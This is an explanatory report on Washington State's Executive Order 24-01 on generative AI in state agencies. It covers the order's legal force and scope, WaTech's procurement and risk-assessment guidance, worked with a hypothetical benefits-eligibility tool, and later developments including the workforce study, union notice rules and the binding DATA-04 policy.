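# Washington State's Executive Order 24-01 on generative AI in state government

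## What does Executive Order 24-01 require, and what legal force does it have?

Executive Order 24-01 is an instruction to Washington's state agencies about generative artificial intelligence (AI), software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Governor Jay Inslee, a Democrat, signed it on 30 January 2024, and it took effect immediately. It gave a few agencies roughly eight to twelve months to write the state's rules for buying, assessing and monitoring the technology, to plan training for state workers, and to study the effect on their jobs. The order governs the state's own use of AI and places no duties on companies that sell nothing to the state.

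A Washington governor can issue an executive order with the force of law only where a statute or the state constitution supplies the power. *AGO 1991 No. 21*, a formal opinion from the Washington Attorney General's Office on a wetlands order, distinguishes such orders from policy statements, which are meant only to persuade, and from directives, which communicate the governor's wishes to agencies. Orders with the force of law are usually issued in emergencies. Once a governor has declared an emergency, for example, a statute allows a curfew, and anyone who wilfully breaks it commits a crime. The Washington Secretary of State's *Governors' executive orders over the years* gives the orders around the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens as a historic example. Some states, including Massachusetts, recognize some inherent power in the governor's office, but Washington's supreme court declined to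 do so in 1898.

The 1991 opinion is legal advice, not a court ruling, but its reasoning closely fits Executive Order 24-01. Inslee invoked the constitution and statutes in general terms and cited no law delegating power over AI, so the order is a directive. The governor can enforce it through the power over appointments, since the head of a cabinet agency who ignores a directive can lose the job.

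### Before the order

Well before chatbots became popular, Washington legislators introduced bills in 2019 and 2021 to regulate automated decision systems, which are software that makes or helps make decisions about people. The 2021 bill failed, as the Washington Office of Privacy and Data Protection's *What are Automated Decision Systems* (2022) recounts, but it led to $12,000 for a workgroup in the 2021–23 state budget.

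The workgroup's 28 members came from agencies, universities and advocacy groups, and they held ten two-hour meetings. The Washington Office of the Chief Information Officer's *Automated Decision-Making Systems Workgroup Report* (2021) contains their seven recommendations. Among other things, the members wanted agencies to assess new systems when buying them, evaluate those already running, disclose their use, audit them for unequal effects, and train staff about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The members could not agree on how to define an automated decision system. Some wanted to include anything with an algorithm, even an Excel spreadsheet with built-in formulas, while others worried that such a broad definition would cover too many trivial systems.

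That disagreement also affected the state's attempt to count its systems. In 2022, Inslee directed Washington Technology Solutions (WaTech), the agency that runs shared technology services and sets technology policy, to make a preliminary inventory. WaTech's *Automated Decision Systems Inventory* (2023) reports 31 automated decision systems among 6,125 applications in 2022, and 129 among 8,379 in 2023. The increase doesn't measure growth, because WaTech changed the question. In 2022 it asked agencies whether an application was an automated decision system, and told them to leave out software that only applies criteria already set in law. In 2023 it asked whether the application used personal information and whether it made decisions affecting people, and listed every application for which both answers were yes.

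Neither list looks like a reliable full count. The 2022 list has no entries from the Department of Corrections, although the workgroup had spent part of the previous year examining that department's risk assessment tool. It also has none from the Health Care Authority, which supplied 36 of the 129 entries a year later. Some agencies left the question blank. WaTech itself recommended following up with the people who run these applications to examine them more closely.

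In August 2023, WaTech issued interim guidelines on generative AI, which it describes as an initial framework for responsible use. Use was then "in its infancy", with staff trying the tools on summaries and on rewriting documents in plain language. In December, WaTech issued its *ADS Procurement Guidance* (2023) on automated decision systems, which it offered as a resource and expressly not as legal advice.

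Governor Inslee's office said the order was meant to prepare the state for generative AI. Its press release, *Generative AI* (Washington Governor's Office, 2024), cited how quickly people and businesses were adopting the technology, and models with quality limitations, privacy and security problems and a record of reinforcing social biases. The office also expected benefits, and in WaTech's *Gov. Inslee signs executive order to prepare the state for generative AI*, Nick Stowe, the state's chief technology officer, suggested language translation, code generation and contract management. Katy Ruckle, the state's chief privacy officer, told Golden (2024), in *Washington state to develop guidelines for agencies using generative artificial intelligence*, that the aim was to keep using generative AI in ways that help the public while putting "guardrails" around the riskier uses.

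### The nine tasks

The order is titled "Artificial Intelligence", but its definitions are narrower. AGORA's *Washington EO 24-01 (Artificial Intelligence)* (2024) reproduces the full text, which defines generative AI as technology that "can create content" when "prompted by a user". It defines a high-risk generative AI system as one that creates "a high risk to natural persons' health and safety or fundamental rights". Sections 2 to 10 assign the work, which WaTech has also set out in a table similar to the one in this report.

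| Section | Task | Lead | Partners | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Report on possible generative AI projects, with a plan for pilots | WaTech | Cabinet agencies | September 2024 |
| 3 | Initial guidelines for procurement, use and monitoring | WaTech | Department of Enterprise Services (DES) | September 2024 |
| 4 | Training plan for state workers | DES | WaTech, Office of Equity | January 2025 |
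| 5 | Guidelines for judging the impact on vulnerable communities | WaTech | Office of Equity, community members, Tribal governments, subject experts, other agencies | December 2024 |
| 6 | Updated procurement and contract templates | DES | WaTech | January 2025 |
| 7 | Accountability framework for fair, ethical and equitable use | Office of Equity | WaTech, DES, Workforce Training and Education Coordinating Board | September 2024 |
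| 8 | Guidance on risk assessments for high-risk generative AI systems | WaTech | None named | December 2024 |
| 9 | Assessment of the effect on the state workforce, with strategies and support for workers | Office of Financial Management (OFM) | WaTech, the workforce board, organizations representing state employees | December 2024 |
| 10 | Research opportunities and partnerships | Workforce Training and Education Coordinating Board | Research institutes | January 2025 |

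DES oversees state purchasing, so it is responsible for the contract templates. OFM is responsible for the workforce study because it includes the State Human Resources Division.

Most of these tasks end in a document, which is normal for a first order on a new technology but limits what the order itself requires of an agency that wants to deploy a new tool. Section 8 directs WaTech to produce guidance on risk assessments and specifies what an assessment must cover: who supplied the system, its purpose, whether it is fit for that purpose, which communities it affects, what harm it could do, what would reduce that harm, and how the agency governs AI generally. The order does not explicitly require an agency to complete an assessment before deployment, though that is clearly the intent. Similarly, the guidelines in Section 5 "shall inform whether and how" an agency deploys a system, but an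 agency could consider them carefully and deploy the system even if they weigh against it.

The firmest provision is in section 3. Inslee required the procurement guidelines to have vendors certify that they run an AI governance program consistent with the AI Risk Management Framework if they provide a high-risk generative AI system to an agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published that framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (identify where a system will operate and whom it affects), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). The framework is voluntary, and *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on how jurisdictions govern AI, describes it as written for organizations managing their own risk.

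The certification condition would make this voluntary framework a requirement for vendors that sell to the state. A governor's directive cannot bind a private company by itself, so the condition binds vendors through the purchase. It also concerns the company more than the product. A vendor could truthfully certify a sound governance program and still sell an agency a system that performs badly on that agency's cases, so the certificate does not replace the fitness assessment in section 8.

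The order also directs WaTech to build on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document of October 2022. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of governance frameworks, summarizes the Blueprint as five protections with an emphasis on assessing risk before deployment and monitoring afterwards. The protections are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Section 3 of the order requires Washington's guidelines to address the first three, along with cybersecurity. It omits notice and the human alternative, the two protections that matter most to a person trying to contest a decision. WaTech could still include both, and the instruction to "build on" the Blueprint arguably supports doing so, but the order did not require either.

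### What "high risk" leaves out

The order counts a system as high-risk only if it is generative and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Its examples are law enforcement, health care, employment, critical infrastructure, the use of biometric data to identify people, and the running of democratic processes. Much of the AI in these fields falls outside the definition because it doesn't create content at a user's prompt. Face recognition software, for example, typically compares one image with others and returns a match or a score, and software that forecasts load on a power grid returns a number.

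The order does not cover Washington ONE (WA ONE), the Corrections tool that the workgroup studied, because the tool makes predictions and does not generate content. Yet few state systems seem to have a stronger claim to be called high-risk. WA ONE sorts people in prison or under community supervision by their risk of reoffending. This classification is the main factor in how and how often officers supervise them, and the accompanying needs assessment can influence where a person serves a sentence. About 27,000 adults have a WA ONE classification at any time, according to the Washington Office of the Chief Information Officer. The vendor treats the algorithm as proprietary. Its accuracy score was 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, and the workgroup judged the testing for bias inadequate. The order would apply if Corrections bought a chatbot to summarize the same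 people's files.

The order's wording is slightly ambiguous because Sections 5 and 8 sometimes refer to an "AI System" or a "High-Risk AI System" without the word "generative". But the order defines neither phrase, and they read most naturally as shorthand for the terms it does define.

Other rules cover some AI systems that the order does not. Rules in a separate state statute on government use of face recognition took effect in July 2021, according to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report*. The Washington Office of Privacy and Data Protection lists accountability reports, testing, training and some limits on surveillance among the statute's provisions. For other predictive systems, the only statewide AI guidance was the voluntary December 2023 document until December 2025, when WaTech's *DATA 04 AI Policy* (2025) extended coverage to "AI-enabled technologies", whether or not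 they are generative.

The narrow scope is still reasonable. The workgroup had spent many hours on the meaning of "automated decision system" without settling it, and two inventories had produced very different lists. By contrast, most officials can recognize a tool that writes text or makes pictures. Employees were also starting to use generative AI on their own. The drawback is that the order sorts systems first by how they work and only then by how they can affect people.

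### Whom it binds, and what a resident can do about it

Inslee addressed the order to "all executive and small cabinet agencies". The governor's office lists 24 agencies in its *Executive Cabinet* and 32 in its *Small Cabinet*, and the governor appoints the head of each. These agencies include most of the large departments, such as Corrections, Social and Health Services, Employment Security and the State Patrol.

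Many public bodies in Washington are outside the order. The Washington Office of Financial Management's *2025 State Org Chart* (2025) places the courts, the legislature and the separately elected officials, such as the attorney general and the superintendent of public instruction, outside the governor's line of command. The public universities and the Department of Fish and Wildlife answer to boards or commissions. Bodies governed this way had 15 of the 129 systems in the 2023 inventory. The order also excludes cities and counties, so its "law enforcement" example covers the State Patrol but not city police departments or county sheriffs.

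Within the cabinets, the order has no expiry date but depends on the governor's continued interest, because a successor can withdraw it with a signature. At the federal level, President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, about fifteen months after it was issued (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). In Washington, K.D. Chapman-See, the director of OFM, was still relying on Inslee's order in August 2025, seven months after he left office, in a memo to the same two groups of agencies (*Directive on Implementation of New Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Represented Employees*, 2025).

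The order contains no penalty for an agency that misses a deadline or ignores the guidance. It also provides no funding, because only the legislature can appropriate money. Agencies had to do the work with their existing staff and budgets.

Section 11 tells agencies to carry out the order consistently with state and federal law, and provides that federal law prevails over any conflicting part of the order, as it would anyway. The stated reason is the expectation of a "harmonized state-federal legal landscape", which has not arrived. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes federal AI governance as executive and voluntary, with the binding rules coming from the states and from laws on particular sectors. In July 2025 Congress declined to enact a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 a presidential order set up a litigation task force and tied some federal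 funds to states' AI statutes. Executive Order 24-01 seems an unlikely target of the presidential order because it is not a statute and concerns the state's own conduct.

Under Section 12, the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court against the state, its agencies or its employees. Suppose an agency uses a generative system to draft benefits decisions, skips the risk assessment, and refuses someone help because the draft contained a fabricated fact about them. That person cannot sue the agency for violating the order. They would have to rely on law that also covers mistakes by human officials, such as any appeal the benefits program allows, or Washington's Law Against Discrimination if the error was linked to race, sex or another protected trait. They would also have to find out that AI was involved, and the order does not require agencies to tell them.

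The year before the order, legislators considered a bill on automated decision systems with much stronger remedies. According to a Washington State Legislature bill report, the 2023 bill would have required agencies to publish an accountability report on each system and to stop using any system whose report was late, unless they had an extension. A person injured by a material violation could have sued for a court order compelling the agency to comply, and recovered attorneys' fees if they won.

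## How does an agency decide whether to buy and use a generative AI system?

WaTech published three guidance documents for agencies, one on procurement in September 2024 and two in December, on risk and on vulnerable communities. An agency can treat them as a single procedure. It identifies its problem and decides whether generative AI suits that problem, rates the risk of the intended use, completes a fuller assessment if the rating is high, consults the people the system would affect, and keeps testing the system once it is running.

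Suppose an agency wants a generative AI tool that reads applications for a benefits program and recommends whether each applicant qualifies. A caseworker could check every recommendation against the application before making the decision, or the agency could treat the recommendation as the decision without anyone reading it first.

### Buying the system

WaTech's *Initial procurement guidelines for public sector procurement, deployment, and monitoring* (2024) divides the process into three phases, which are developing the requirements, buying or building the system and deploying it, and monitoring it. The guidelines cover both intentional generative AI, which an agency sets out to buy, and incidental generative AI, which comes with a product the agency wants for other reasons, such as a case-management program with a button for summarizing files. Including incidental AI makes sense because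 an agency could otherwise acquire a lot of generative AI without deciding to.

WaTech lists ten tasks across three phases. An agency first assesses the use case and evaluates whether to adopt a system at all. From procurement onwards, it weighs the system's advantages against known bias and errors. During monitoring, it tests the system periodically and reassesses it whenever the model, the data or the use changes. The other five tasks apply in all three phases: keeping audit trails, training staff about automation bias, deciding whether the risks are acceptable, letting affected people review decisions, and understanding the training data, inputs and outputs.

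WaTech wants agencies to publish their initial assessment when a high-risk use significantly affects individuals, and to publish the final decision on whether to proceed. It "highly" recommends independent audits of high-risk systems, and wants agencies to give avoiding harm "considerably greater importance" than the benefits. It also wants people to know when a generative system affects them and to have a chance to opt out, though the order required neither.

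Two appendices contain samples agencies can adapt. The first is a 21-item questionnaire about the product, including what data trained the model, what errors it has made, whether anyone independent has tested it for bias, and whether people can challenge its decisions. For the benefits tool, the questions about known errors and independent tests are probably the most useful, because the agency is unlikely to be able to examine the model itself.

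The second sample is a use case assessment. The agency describes the need, costs and benefits, then rates the effect on people, the likelihood of bias or errors, and the system's complexity as low, moderate or high. A three-by-three grid combines effect and likelihood into a score from 1 (most risky) to 5 (least risky). The benefits tool has a high effect on people. If its developer disclosed the information behind the model and tested it for bias and inaccuracy, the likelihood is moderate and the score is 3; if the developer did neither, the score is 1.

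The complexity rating is less helpful. Its top level includes deep learning, which practically all current generative AI uses, so nearly every system would get the top rating. The scale may be left over from the state's earlier work on automated decision systems, some of which follow simple rules.

### The one requirement

WaTech describes the procurement guidelines as "best practices and recommendations", but they contain one requirement. Vendors of high-risk systems must provide a certification, which Inslee had told WaTech to include.

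The guidelines don't include a form for the certificate or specify what evidence a vendor must supply, who checks it, or what happens if it is false. None of the 21 sample questions mentions the certificate, so an agency that relied on the questionnaire alone would miss the only mandatory item. The certificate does appear in the AI Risk Assessment (AIRA), the fuller review for high-risk systems, but agencies don't have to finish that review until implementation, when they may already have signed a contract.

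Whether a vendor needs to certify also depends on how the agency plans to use the product. A chatbot needs a certificate if staff use it to decide who gets benefits, but not if they use it to draft messages about room bookings. A careful agency would therefore rate the planned use before asking for bids and include any required certificate in the bid requirements. In December 2025, WaTech made it mandatory for agencies to demand the certificate, through the statewide policy DATA-04.

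### Which systems get a risk rating

WaTech's *Implementing risk assessments for high-risk AI systems* (2024) separates risks in the model, in the system around it, and in a particular use. The model behind the benefits tool might have learned from unrepresentative data. The system might lack a filter that flags doubtful outputs for a caseworker. Staff might use the tool for a second program whose rules it handles badly. Agencies usually know little about how a developer built a model but have considerable control over how they use it, which is a good reason to rate the risk of each use.

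WaTech also extended the order's definition of high risk from generative AI to all AI, so a predictive tool like WA ONE could need an assessment under the guidance. It was at first unclear whether agencies had to follow the guidance. Its summary "encouraged" them to build it into their work, while its appendix said they "must" rate their AI systems and assess the high-risk ones. DATA-04 later confirmed that they must.

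Rather than create a new review, WaTech proposed adding the rating to reviews that agencies already complete:

- Agencies carry out an information security risk assessment before acquiring a system that will hold data in the two most sensitive of the state's four categories. They repeat it after significant changes, and at least every three years.
- A security design review covers new cloud and internet-facing systems, as well as significant changes to systems that have already passed one.
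- If a project in design review involves personal information, the agency also submits a privacy threshold analysis, a short description of the data and its use. Signs of significant privacy risk lead to a full privacy impact assessment.

The benefits tool would very likely go through all three reviews, since it would process applicants' personal details and probably run on a vendor's cloud. Using existing reviews saves work, and staff already know them. But the reviews mainly examine new technology when an agency installs it, and WaTech concedes that they are "not well-equipped" to find AI outside such a project. If an agency hires a company to run a call center, and the company uses generative AI to summarize the calls, the agency may have nothing to review because it hasn't installed anything. WaTech's remedy is to use procurement requirements and contract terms to make contractors disclose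 their AI.

A vendor can also add a generative feature to software that passed its review years ago, or staff can find a new use for an old feature. A significant change should trigger a new review, but someone at the agency has to notice it first. Otherwise a system with confidential data could wait up to three years for its next scheduled assessment. WaTech again recommends contract terms, along with training and periodic review. These measures are sensible, but contract terms only work if vendors report what they add, and older contracts may not contain them.

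### The matrix, and the benefits tool

To rate a system, the agency scores the magnitude of a possible impact and the likelihood of that impact from 1 to 5.

| Score | Magnitude | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible: no foreseeable impact on people | Remote or improbable |
| 2 | Low: very unlikely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights | Unlikely |
| 3 | Moderate: some impact on people, possibly with indirect effects on health, safety or rights | Possible |
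| 4 | Significant: substantial harm or disruption, either direct in individual cases or indirect and systemic | Likely |
| 5 | Severe or catastrophic: serious harm, injury or violation of rights | Probable |

The agency then multiplies the two scores. In WaTech's May 2025 training slides, *Introduction to Navigating AI Risks* (2025), a product of 1 or 2 is low risk, 3 to 11 is moderate, and 12 to 25 is high. Eight of the 25 possible score combinations are high risk.

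WaTech's example of a low-risk system is a generative tool that staff use only for internal messages about logistics, with a person reviewing every output. It has no foreseeable impact on people and any impact is remote, so it scores 1 × 1 = 1.

The scores for the benefits tool are illustrative. A wrongful refusal could leave someone without money for food or rent, so 4 seems a fair score for magnitude with or without a caseworker, but human review lowers the likelihood. If the caseworker catches most errors, a wrongful refusal might be "unlikely", and the tool scores 4 × 2 = 8, a moderate risk. Without review, wrongful refusals become "likely", and the score is 4 × 4 = 16, a high risk. This agrees with WaTech's example of a high-risk system, which can produce biased outputs and makes decisions affecting fundamental rights with no human review. WaTech's earlier slides, *Navigating AI in the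 Public Sector* (2024), also treat recommendations as less risky than automated decisions.

But the moderate score depends on the agency rating a wrongful refusal "unlikely". If the agency rates it "possible" instead, the score rises to 12 and the tool is high-risk even with a caseworker. Automation bias makes that rating quite plausible, because a caseworker who has seen hundreds of good recommendations may stop checking them closely. A moderate rating also fits poorly with WaTech's *Navigating AI Risks* (2025), which lists evaluating eligibility for public benefits as a potential high-risk use without distinguishing between tools that advise and tools that decide.

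WaTech also does not specify whether "likelihood" means the chance of harm to one applicant or to anyone in the program, and it attaches no percentages to the five levels. Suppose that, even with review, the tool causes a wrongful refusal in 1% of cases and the program receives 10,000 applications a year. Harm to any one applicant is unlikely, but about 100 people a year would wrongly lose benefits, so harm to someone is almost certain. The score is 8 if the agency judges likelihood for one applicant and 20 if it judges likelihood across the program.

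WaTech acknowledges that likelihood and magnitude "can be difficult to quantify" for such a new technology. It suggests that agencies consider the approach in Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Under that law, a system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a decision with a significant effect on matters such as housing, health care or an essential government service. The benefits tool would probably be high-risk in both versions, unless the caseworker gave its recommendations very little weight. WaTech also allows agencies to treat a system as high-risk when the harm would be grave but the chance is very low. Without that discretion, a catastrophic but unlikely harm would rate as only moderate, because it scores 5 × 2 = 10.

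Of the two approaches, Colorado's looks safer for decisions about individuals. It would cover some harmless systems, but that would only lead to unnecessary assessments.

### Completing the AIRA

If the rating is high, the agency completes the AIRA. In each section, it identifies risks, records what it has done about them, and commits to ways of measuring and monitoring them. The table combines the outline in the December 2024 guidance with questions from WaTech's July 2025 slides, and applies each section to the benefits tool.

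| AIRA section | What the agency considers | For the benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System identification and contacts | Project, agency contacts, vendors | Which program and which vendor |
| 2. System information and operating context | Type of AI, purpose, laws, money and expertise | Eligibility rules and appeal rights |
| 3. Public purpose and social benefit | Who benefits, how to measure success, why AI is the best option | Whether a simpler form would work as well |
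| 4. Safe, secure and resilient | Role of humans, harmful outputs, connected systems | Who checks recommendations and can override them |
| 5. Valid and reliable | Accuracy measures, misuse, response to incidents | How often the tool is wrong, and how the agency finds out |
| 6. Fairness, inclusion and non-discrimination | Who could suffer, measures of bias, community involvement | Wrongful refusals by language, race or disability |
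| 7. Privacy and data protection | Personal information, notice, ways to opt out | Use of applicants' income and health details |
| 8. Accountability and responsibility | Feedback, vendor certification, environmental impact | The vendor's certificate and a route for complaints |
| 9. Transparency and auditability | Notice to users, alternatives, logs, public records | A record of each recommendation for use in an appeal |
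| 10. Explainable and interpretable | How far anyone can explain the system, sources for its outputs | The rule and the document behind each recommendation |

The two versions of the tool differ most in section 4. If a caseworker reviews the output, the agency has to explain how it makes sure that reviewers understand their responsibilities. If the tool acts alone, the agency has to account for that and describe what else would catch a harmful output. Section 10 also differs, because a caseworker can use a citation to the right rule to confirm a recommendation before it takes effect. Without a caseworker, the citation helps only if the applicant appeals a refusal.

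If the agency gives the tool with a caseworker a moderate score because of the human review, it doesn't have to complete an AIRA. Yet the AIRA is where it would examine most closely whether that review works. The initial rating includes a question about the role of humans, but an agency could answer it in a sentence. Completing the AIRA for both versions would be prudent, and WaTech encourages agencies to use it beyond the minimum.

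Under the guidance, no assessment result automatically bars a system. An agency could record a serious risk, describe a weak safeguard and still proceed. But the assessment creates a written record, which would make that decision harder to defend later.

### Vulnerable communities and Tribal governments

Section 6 of the AIRA depends on knowing whom the system could hurt. WaTech's *Guidelines for Deployment of Generative AI* (2024), written with the state's Office of Equity, covers how to identify and involve those people. Its list of vulnerable groups includes older people, children, people with disabilities, racial and ethnic minorities, LGBTQIA+ people, immigrants, people with low incomes and people without housing. WaTech also suggests considering limited English, digital literacy and remote locations.

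For a benefits program, that list could include almost every applicant. The agency still has to work out which applicants the tool is likely to treat worse, such as people whose answers it misreads because they write in a second language. The guidelines offer indicators like age, income and education, but no method for ranking the groups.

WaTech wants agencies to contact communities early, choose accessible times and places, pay people for their contributions, and report back on what happened. Agencies should avoid presenting a finished decision and calling it engagement. WaTech describes five levels of engagement: communicate, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. The state leads the first three, shares decisions with the community in the fourth, and supports community-led work in the fifth. The agency chooses the level, but WaTech recommends collaboration when a community has a strong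 interest in the outcome and can take part without being exploited, which seems to fit the benefits tool.

Washington's 29 federally recognized tribes are sovereign governments. A new or revised program that affects them may require formal consultation, so inviting tribal members to a public meeting may not be enough. WaTech directs agencies to their tribal relations staff, the state's statute on government-to-government relations, and agreements such as the Centennial Accord.

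The guidelines are most concrete about measuring performance. In WaTech's example, an agency has more material than its contractors can translate and considers using a generative AI tool. It first records the contractors' average time for a standard translation, then tracks the tool's average for 12 months and compares the two. It can also count the additional languages it offers and the staff time it saves. These figures are useful, but none of them measures accuracy, so a tool could do well on all of them while mistranslating details as important as an appeal deadline.

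Judging whether outcomes are equitable is much less exact. WaTech recommends audits and data analysis to detect bias, and these can produce numbers. But most of its criteria are open questions, such as whether outputs "positively affect vulnerable communities" and whether the benefits will last. Some of this is unavoidable, since one set of numerical standards would be unlikely to suit both a translation tool and a benefits tool. An agency could, for example, compare how often caseworkers overturn the benefits tool's recommendations for applicants who write in English and in Spanish. The guidelines set no threshold, so if the agency found a gap of three percentage points, it would have to decide for itself whether to fix the tool, restrict it or stop using it.

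## What changed for agencies and state workers after the order?

When WaTech published its guidance, state agencies had run only a few experiments with generative AI, and the state had no data on how the technology affected its workforce. Most of the guidance stayed advisory until December 2025, when WaTech made much of it mandatory through DATA-04. By then, state employees' unions had won the right to advance notice of new tools, but not a vote on whether agencies adopt them.

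### Two pilots and a sandbox

The Department of Social and Health Services (DSHS) bought a product that interprets during meetings so that its staff could talk with clients who speak little English, and tried connecting it to the department's existing technology. According to WaTech's *State of Washington Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024), DSHS mainly learned from the pilot that it needed a controlled environment for testing the software safely and more guidance on configuring it and deploying it across the department. WaTech's summary describes the tool as already in use with clients, which is somewhat inconsistent with DSHS's finding that it lacked a safe place to test it.

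The second pilot was a chatbot for field staff in DSHS's Developmental Disabilities Administration. It answers questions that staff would otherwise take to a specialist, and directs them to training materials and contacts. The order provided no money, so WaTech paid for the chatbot through a modernization program that the Legislature had authorized in 2023. DSHS launched two test environments and was considering expanding the chatbot to the rest of the administration, and eventually to the whole department. DSHS also learned that it needed a better process for updating its instructional documents, because the chatbot would give outdated answers if it relied on outdated documents.

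WaTech called the chatbot pilot a success but gave no figures for either project, such as how many people used the tools, how often the answers or translations were right, or how much time staff saved. The pilots are therefore weak evidence that the tools work, though they are good evidence of what an agency needs before deployment.

To address the problem DSHS ran into, WaTech proposed a sandbox, a closed environment where agencies could try AI tools without touching live systems. WaTech would set the security controls and policies, and agencies could create their own test spaces within them. It planned to choose the first environments based on the proposed use and how ready the technology and the agency were. The plan had a phased timeline, but WaTech cautioned that the pace depended on available resources and expertise. It also proposed central licensing, partly because smaller agencies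 might not be able to afford the tools.

### What workers expected

In May 2024, WaTech and the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, surveyed state and local government employees about AI and received 131 valid responses. Writing assistance was the most common use, followed by summarizing and coding.

The Washington Office of Financial Management included other results in its workforce study for the order, *Impact of generative artificial intelligence on the Washington state workforce* (2024).

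| View of AI | Staff | Managers | Executives | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to make the workforce significantly more efficient | 57.1% | 64.4% | 77.8% | 64.5% |
| Likely to augment people's tasks | 62.9% | 86.7% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| Likely to change how most people work | 60.0% | 68.9% | 44.4% | 60.5% |
| Likely to fully automate some current jobs | 42.9% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| Job automation is a risk to labor rights | 55.6% | 41.7% | 32.1% | 46.5% |

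OFM concluded that frontline employees were the most likely to expect AI to alter or fully automate their jobs, but the figures support only the part about automation. Managers were more likely than staff to expect a change in how most people work. The percentages imply that only about 35 staff, 45 managers and 27 executives answered the questions about likely effects, so the gap on full automation is between 15 staff and 9 executives. Job automation wasn't the most common worry across all respondents, of whom 76% chose accuracy as a risk, 76% privacy and 69% biased or discriminatory inputs or outputs.

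### The workforce report

The order directed OFM to assess the effect of generative AI on state workers, but the state had no inventory of how agencies were using the technology and no employment data that could show an effect. OFM instead convened a workgroup of 23 people, 11 of them representing labor organizations, and combined their views with existing research. The group met between June and November 2024, mostly in November because many members had been busy negotiating union contracts.

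The result is best read as a record of what each side wanted. The workgroup agreed on training during working hours, extra help for employees who are less comfortable with technology, and worker involvement when agencies introduce new tools. It assumed agencies would adopt the tools and focused on how to do so well.

The union representatives worried about job losses, heavier workloads, biased hiring tools and leaks of employees' data. Sarah Lorenzini, who represents professional and technical employees, expected engineers who rely on generative AI to lose their design skills, which would force the state to hire consultants at a higher cost. Joey Hicklin of the Washington Public Employees Association described understaffed departments using the tools more heavily and less carefully, while supervisors cut the time allowed for checking the output. If that is common, it weakens human review,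 the main safeguard in WaTech's risk guidance, which gives a system a lower risk rating when a person reviews its output.

OFM also cited a McKinsey survey in which 55% of heavy users of generative AI reported burnout, compared with 32% of the whole sample. Overworked people may be more likely to turn to AI, as Hicklin's account suggests, so the survey doesn't show that AI causes burnout.

The workgroup split over who should decide how the state uses generative AI. Union representatives wanted a vote in all state decisions about the technology, from data standards to training. They also wanted agencies to assess the effects with represented employees before widespread adoption, and to move displaced workers into other jobs without loss of pay. OFM held that management has the right to choose its technology, and that deciding jointly with unions would probably cause costly delays. It offered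 to tell unions which tools it had chosen and why, so that they could bargain over the effects.

### Notice, but no veto

On 25 August 2025, OFM turned that offer into an instruction. Chapman-See told cabinet agencies to give unions six months' notice before implementing any new generative AI technology that will cause a "consequential change" in the wages, hours or working conditions of the employees they represent. Agencies must explain why they chose the technology, what they want it to achieve, when it will start and how they expect it to affect employees. The memo does not define "consequential" and refers agencies with questions to their labor negotiators.

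A union can then demand to bargain over the effects, but the agency does not have to wait for the talks to finish before using the technology. If an agency gives notice on 1 March, it can generally start using the tool on 1 September without an agreement. There may be exceptions, because under the memo agencies must also meet any additional bargaining obligations before implementing a tool.

The memo has a firmer rule on employment decisions. Agencies may not rely exclusively on generative AI to hire, promote or discipline people, or to make other decisions about the work of a union-represented employee. Someone with relevant experience and authority has to review and validate the output. The union representatives had asked for almost exactly this in 2024. However, the agency decides who is qualified to do the review, and the rule covers only generative AI, so it could exclude software that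 ranks job applicants with a numerical score.

House Bill 1622 would have required public employers to bargain with unions before adopting AI that affected wages or performance evaluations. A 2002 state law prohibits bargaining over technology for classified employees, according to Spokane Public Radio's *WA Legislature to consider requiring union talks over government use of AI* (2025). Public employers must still bargain over a tool's effects on wages, hours and working conditions, but April Sims, president of the Washington State Labor Council, argued that those talks come after the tool is in place. The bill would also have covered cities and other local employers, which the OFM memo does not.

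The House passed the bill on 8 March 2025 (Washington State House Democrats, *Give workers a voice on new technologies being introduced in their workspaces*, 2025), but it died in a Senate committee. A House committee revived it in January 2026 with an amendment that would have let vendors update AI tools already in use without new bargaining. The bill then missed the February deadline for a full House vote, and the Association of Washington Cities considers it dead for that session (*AI bargaining bill fails to advance out of the House*, 2026).

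The cities argued that the bill would take a business decision away from elected leaders, and that bargaining over every tool would be slow and expensive now that so much software includes AI. They were open to a requirement to notify and consult employees outside collective bargaining. State workers already have something close to this under the OFM memo, so the disagreement was over whether unions should be able to delay a decision.

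The Washington Federation of State Employees also disputed the bill's estimated cost. The main estimate assumed that state agencies would have to catalogue all their existing AI to see what the bill covered, but WFSE (2026) noted that a new WaTech policy already required them to do so within their existing resources.

### DATA-04, the binding policy

The state's chief information officer adopted that policy, DATA-04, on 11 December 2025. Most of its provisions set out what agencies "must" do. Some apply to all AI and others only to generative AI.

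| Duty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Name an AI contact | All AI |
| Identify applications that use AI in the yearly inventory, and specify which use generative AI | All AI |
| Define the intended outcome and check that the technology suits it | All AI |
| Determine whether a system is high-risk and, if so, complete an AIRA before implementing it | All AI |
| Monitor outputs for accuracy, with controls that match the risk | All AI |
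| Train every employee within 60 days of starting and at least once a year | All AI |
| Be transparent about how AI processes personal information | All AI |
| Keep non-public data out of unlicensed AI tools unless a suitable contract is in place | All AI |
| Take reasonable steps to make generated content accurate and reduce harm | Generative AI |
| Require the vendor to certify a governance program consistent with the NIST framework | High-risk generative AI |
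| Write an adoption plan that includes yearly monitoring and opt-outs | High-risk generative AI |

DATA-04 defines AI as machine learning and related technologies that use data to train statistical models. This is much broader than the order's definition of generative AI, but it leaves out software that only follows fixed rules, so it may not cover some of the 129 automated decision systems in the 2023 inventory.

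The Department of Corrections uses a tool called WA ONE to predict reoffending. If its model meets the policy's definition, Corrections has to list it, monitor its outputs and determine whether it is high-risk. But the strictest duties still apply only to generative AI, the order's focus. WA ONE isn't generative, so its vendor doesn't need a certificate and Corrections doesn't need an adoption plan or an opt-out.

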